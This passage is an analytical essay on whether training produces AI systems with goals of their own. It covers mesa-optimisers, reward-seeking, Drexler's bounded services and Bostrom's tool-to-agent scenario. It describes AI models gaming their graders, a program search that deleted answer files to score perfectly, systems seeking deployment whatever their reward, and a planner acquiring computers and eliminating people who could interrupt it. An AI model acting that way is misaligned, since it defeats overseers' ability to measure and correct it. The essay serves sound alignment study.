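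Two layers are enough for this search. The first copies information between neighbouring tokens so that both ends of each link are available in one place. In the second, one attention head gives a high score to every point that the current point links to, and cancels the score if the search has already visited that point. Another head gives a lower score to the point from which the search first reached the current one. The model therefore moves to an unvisited linked point if there is one, and otherwise goes back.

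Ma and Sojoudi prove that an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, learns the attention weights for the second layer. The resulting procedure works on every graph with the same number of points, including graphs that never appeared in training. They also tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-point graphs, and errors fell at the predicted rates.

The proof requires carefully arranged training:

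- The researchers fix the first layer in advance, along with the parts of the second layer that turn attention into output. Training changes only what the second layer attends to.
- The weights it changes start from small values with a particular pattern.
- All the training examples use one graph shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, and every way of numbering its points is equally common.
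- The examples show the correct search step by step, including the moves back from dead ends.

The last condition matters most for the inner optimiser argument. The proof shows that gradient descent can turn demonstrations of search into a procedure that works on new graphs, but not that training would discover search if it rewarded only correct final answers. The Sokoban network is better evidence on that point because its training included no demonstrations.

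The two-layer model also does not use the target when it chooses a move. It explores until it happens to reach the target and then stops, so it barely meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. Ma and Sojoudi show that deeper networks can take the target into account. A network with *k* layers can check whether the target lies within 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> steps, which is 2 steps with three layers and 129 with ten. But they constructed these networks by hand and did not prove that training would produce them.

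### Which objective would the search have?

If training did produce an inner optimiser, its objective could still differ from the supplied one. Hubinger and colleagues express this as two nested choices:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy they produce, *O*<sub>base</sub> is the supplied objective, and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> is the inner objective, which the network's own search uses. That search selects the policy that does best on the inner objective, while training selects the weights whose policy does best on the supplied one. The inner objective affects training only through the policy, so two networks with different inner objectives but the same behaviour do equally well.

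In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the supplied objective is to have the lamp on. A system whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as possible. The delay lets an observer tell that the reward comes from the lamp, but training does not favor the first system, since both earn the same reward.

A substitute objective can be easier to act on than the intended one. A child who cared only about having descendants would need to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce the chance of having them twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less thought. Training might likewise give a network an objective that is easy to act on, leaving it more computation for planning. Hubinger and colleagues add that many wrong objectives can fit the same training data, and some will be simpler than the right one.

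However, training does not choose among objectives at random, so the number of wrong ones is weak evidence of how likely any of them is. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. The nested formula shows that a mismatch is possible, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that it sometimes happens, but neither shows how often it happens in general.

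An inner search may also have no fixed objective. The general-purpose search that johnswentworth describes accepts whatever goal it is given, as a route planner does. In a language model, the goal could come from the prompt. A network could also produce a different objective for each situation, such as capturing a queen in one chess position and protecting a king in another. It is reasonable to say that both serve the more general aim of winning if that aim is shown to predict what the network does across many situations. A search that can serve any goal is good evidence of general reasoning but weak evidence that the system has a goal of its own.

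Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives reason to doubt both. A program could search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. Many people pursue goals, but they don't seem to choose their actions by consulting a single goal built into the brain.

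### Pursuing an end without searching

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that "optimiser" covers two different things. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and return the best. Its failed attempts use up only time and computing. A controller gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and keep the best one, so every correction matters.

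Gradient descent is a selection process on this account. It tries one setting of the weights after another and measures the loss, and the early settings can be useless as long as the final one is good. It is an imperfect example because it considers only small changes to the current weights and measures the loss on samples of data. If a company trained a network while customers were using it, every bad update would matter, and the process would look more like control.

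Gradient descent often produces a controller, such as a policy for playing a game. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it, as chess programs do when they compare many possible moves before making one. But a selection process can also produce a controller that doesn't search. Natural selection produced plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A missile may even use a simple model of where its target is and still steer by a formula instead of searching.

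This weakens the inner optimiser argument as a prediction, because gradient descent is a search but need not produce networks that search. It also widens the concern behind the argument, because a network that never searches could still pursue an unintended end. The maze agents that headed for the corner might work this way, since nobody has shown that they compare possible routes.

Another argument for expecting goals is based on consistent preferences rather than training. Suppose someone will always pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea. They could repeat this cycle for ever, losing three pennies each time. Theorems about choice show that an agent whose preferences are complete and avoid such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One might conclude that any very capable AI system will have goals, because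 it will avoid such obvious mistakes.

Rohin Shah rejects this inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has a goal in any useful sense.

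The *Comment* accepts this logic but holds that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah's conclusion. This objection is partly right, because a system that already cares about outcomes loses some of what it cares about when its choices are inconsistent, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. But consistency can't make a system care about outcomes in the first place. Training might, because a system scored on how its tasks turn out will usually lose reward if its choices keep returning it to where it started. The argument from consistency therefore still depends on what training produces.

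### What varied training favours

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that trained agents generally seek reward. Reward changes the network, but the network need not represent the reward. If a robot receives a reward for picking up litter, training strengthens the computations that led it to notice the litter, approach it and pick it up. The robot may then go after litter without ever considering its reward.

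This is right about how training works, and it fits Hubinger and colleagues' claim that an inner objective can differ from the supplied one, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Training can also strengthen the computation that works out what will earn a reward, because that computation can lead to rewarded actions too. The o3 snapshots that increasingly sided with their grader suggest this sometimes happens.

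*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reinforcement learning more likely to select for reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about reward, over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

As an illustration, suppose an agent has a separate habit for each environment, and reward-seeking starts out a thousand times weaker than any of these habits. Each success multiplies the strength of whatever produced it by 1.1. After 100 successes in a single environment, the habit and reward-seeking have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still a thousand times stronger. If the 100 successes are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each habit is strengthened only 10 times and grows by a factor of 2.6. Reward-seeking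 works in every environment, so it is strengthened all 100 times and grows by a factor of about 13,800, which makes it about five times as strong as any one habit.

The calculation assumes that success in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in all the others. If the network learned a separate version of reward-seeking for each environment, the advantage would disappear. It also assumes that no other general strategy, such as trying to do what users want, gets the same benefit.

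Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

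Variety in training may make some unintended ends less likely and others more likely. It removes coincidences, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But if the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, it also favours strategies that are useful everywhere, some of which may be unintended.

A system that seeks reward, like one that sides with a grader, still serves the objective it was given. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes similar systems that might instead seek high reinforcement for each individual action, or seek to be deployed whatever their reward. Deployment would be an end of the system's own if the system pursued it flexibly. During training, a system that seeks deployment might behave like one that seeks reward, because developers tend to deploy the models that score well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test cases where a high score makes deployment less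 likely.

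## Whether specialised tools turn into self-directed agents

Training on many different tasks may produce reward-seeking. Some writers on AI risk also expect that a specialised tool, such as a program that searches for proofs, could become an agent merely by getting better at its job. They often merge this with another claim, that people have good reasons to turn tools into agents. The two claims need different evidence, because the first depends on how the tool's program works and the second on what people stand to gain.

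### A search that acquires resources

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a tool could start to act like an agent without anyone intending it. The essayist Gwern quotes the main passages in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom imagines a programmer who specifies only what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one. If the problem is hard, good software would also plan its search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It would pick the plan most likely to find a solution in time. Bostrom suggests that a powerful enough planner might choose a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Carrying out this plan could cause an existential catastrophe.

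The original problem need not have anything to do with the outside world. Suppose the software has an hour to find a mathematical proof. Trying short proofs first has a 30% chance of success, building on known theorems has a 50% chance, and renting a thousand extra processors has a 90% chance. A planner that picks the highest number will rent the processors, but only under certain conditions:

- The search space must include actions outside the program. If the planner can only reorder its own steps, renting is not an option.
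- The world model must predict what those actions would do. Otherwise the planner has no way to arrive at the 90%.
- The scoring rule must reward the result without counting too much of the cost. If renting carried a penalty of 50 points, it would score 40 and lose to the known theorems.
- Something must carry out the plan. A program that only prints it for someone to read has not rented anything.

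The table applies these conditions to three kinds of specialised system.

| | Chess engine | Protein predictor | Program-writing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can choose | Legal moves and thinking time | Positions for a protein's atoms | Any program it can write |
| What raises its score | A better result in the game | Closeness to the measured shape | Passing more tests |
| What it can predict | How moves change the board | How a protein folds | Depends on the design |
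| Actions outside the program | None, apart from its moves | None | Whatever the computer allows |

More processors would help a chess engine, but acquiring them is not among the moves it can choose. Engines do plan their own search to a small extent, by deciding how long to search before each move, but they can allocate only the time on their clock. A stronger engine is better at evaluating the same set of options.

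A protein predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the shape it will fold into. Developers train it on shapes that laboratories have already measured. It could learn to predict shapes perfectly without any information about the laboratory using it.

Program-writing search is different because a candidate program can do anything the computer lets it do. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring program gave every candidate perfect marks. The search had no model of files or tests, but running the candidates showed how they affected the scores.

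Blind trial and error can find such a trick because a single step improves the score immediately. Renting processors takes many steps, and a candidate that got halfway would score no better than one that did nothing. This obstacle is much smaller for a language model that writes programs, because it has learned from text how people rent computing power. If it can also run its code on a computer with internet access, it comes much closer to Bostrom's scenario than the other two systems do.

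### Can a narrow aim grow into a broad one?

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that no specialised agent could become a general one just by improving itself. It starts from the traditional account of action, in which beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. On this account, better beliefs do not give an agent new desires. The paper uses Dennett's definition of beliefs and desires, so it does not assume that machines feel anything.

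The paper calls a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it makes the rabbit want to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This can lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to any desire unrelated to the board. If AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

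According to the paper, a new desire has to come from an existing one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Looking out of the window can correct someone's belief that it is raining, but it cannot by itself make them want rain. The paper also holds that a desire can never produce one more productive than itself, so an agent that starts with only unproductive desires will keep to its speciality however much it learns.

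This argument is convincing for AlphaZero but weaker against Bostrom's example. Finding a proof within an hour sounds like a specialised aim, but it could lead a planner that can act outside the program to seek processors, money and freedom from interruption. By the paper's definition, the aim was productive from the start. The paper classifies such cases as "accidental emergence", in which developers build a general agent without realising it. Its example is a machine for making pig iron that learns there is ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. The paper describes such an accident as unlikely but leaves the full argument for elsewhere. It therefore rules out one version of the scenario, and much of the disagreement is now about how easily developers could make this mistake.

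The argument covers only systems that change from within, but AI development normally involves outside influences too. Gradient descent can change what a network pursues without relying on any desire the network already has. In the game with keys and chests, it produced an agent that kept collecting keys when they were useless. Training a specialised model on new tasks could broaden the model's aims, much as natural selection broadened those of animals.

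It can also be hard to tell which desire a system has. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a program earns points when its character saves sheep, and it learns to avoid a wolf that can kill the character. Tegmark interprets this as a goal of self-preservation. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* replies that the program has learned only a sequence of moves and would not avoid other predators. Putting a different predator in the game would test this claim.

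### Why people turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky says a tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. By this definition, people can turn many tools into agents by changing only the last step. A chess engine that suggests moves becomes an agent when someone lets it play them, but it isn't self-directed because it doesn't gain a new aim.

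Gwern argues that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People also make mistakes. In advanced chess, where a person and a computer play as a team, the person chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a wrong click.

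YouTube made a similar change when it switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

Gwern's more unusual argument is that agents will also be better at learning and reasoning, because these involve decisions about data, computation and actions. Suppose 1,000 samples are lined up, and every sample from some unknown point onwards is contaminated. A program that receives test results for randomly picked samples will typically need several hundred to find that point, while one that chooses which samples to test can start in the middle, halve the range each time and finish within ten tests. A network can similarly benefit from choosing which parts of an input to examine,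 how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

The halving program makes decisions, but only about which sample to test next. It shows that choosing data speeds up learning, not that a good learner needs aims in the wider world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, argued similarly that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Such goals can be just as limited. If every option is a computation within a fixed budget, no choice among them can get the system more computers. Gwern's argument from speed and cost is stronger because it doesn't depend on such a broad definition of "agent".

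Leaving the last step to people is not a complete safeguard either. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical tool whose plan begins with killing two people. People would soon stop following the plan, so it would achieve nothing. If developers score a tool on what its plans achieve, it would therefore favour plans that nobody wants to stop, whether or not they are good.

### General ability from bounded services

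*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that developers score a tool's advice on the assumption that the client follows it, rather than by its expected results. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, but there is only a 20% chance of that, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. Judged by expected results, A scores 2 and B scores 5.4, and the tool could raise either score by being more persuasive. Under Drexler's proposal, A scores 10 and B scores 6, and persuasion doesn't change either score. Clients would still have to notice any harm that the score leaves out. Drexler also expects competition to favour advice that is appealing but bad.

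His main argument is that general ability does not require a general agent. Many separate services could supply it, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Translation, for example, benefits from knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but the job ends when the text is ready. Services could also be combined to design a spacecraft. One could discuss the client's wishes, another could turn them into a technical specification, and others could generate and test designs. People would then decide what to build. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding.

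Drexler argues that strong optimisation would keep each component to its task, because anything else wastes resources. This holds only if the score penalises resource use. In the proof example, renting extra processors helps with the task, so optimisation favours it unless the score includes the rental cost.

Drexler accepts that people will hand some decisions to AI systems where speed matters, such as in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks they have little reason to hand over long-term strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. But he sees no sharp line between services and agents. He warns that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals such as making money.

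### What has happened since

Drexler's model has done badly as a forecast about general systems. In 2019 he wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what a single system's generalisation across all human knowledge could mean. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrated the point with Google Translate and AlphaGo, separate systems that it saw no reason to combine into one AI. Single language models now translate, write programs and prove theorems, though specialised programs are still the obvious choice for playing Go. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler (2025) describes being a generalist as a specialised role within a larger ecosystem. This description fits current products better, but it gives general models a much larger place than he did in 2019.

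Researchers are still actively working on building systems out of parts. ACM CAIS's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 61 papers for a research conference, 25 of them on architectural patterns and composition. One of those 25, judging by its title, reports that unified text optimisation can outperform specialised systems. The count shows that many researchers are interested in combining components, but it doesn't show that this works better than using a single model.

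There is also demand for agents. In October 2026, *Simon Willison's Weblog* quoted Ben Hylak's wish for every product to be a service that feeds into an agent, so that the user never has to think about what lies underneath (Willison, 2026). This is one person's remark, but it fits the way developers already give language models memory and tools. In such a product, the agent acts for the user, as Gwern rightly says people want, and bounded services can do much of the work, as Drexler argues.

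None of this shows that the underlying methods contain goals. In the proof example, the planner always picks the plan with the highest score. It builds on known theorems if it can only reorder its own steps, and it rents processors if it has a payment account and a model of what processors do. Since the method is the same in both cases, the aim of acquiring resources must come from the combination of an objective, a set of options and a way of predicting their results, rather than from the method itself.

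That aim would also be only a means to the proof. It could still be dangerous, but the system would be self-directed only if it abandoned the proof for some other end. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, suggests that people's intuitions about intelligence come from having known only minds that evolved. Animals have ends of their own, but nothing in Bostrom's argument explains how a better search for proofs would give a system an end of its own.
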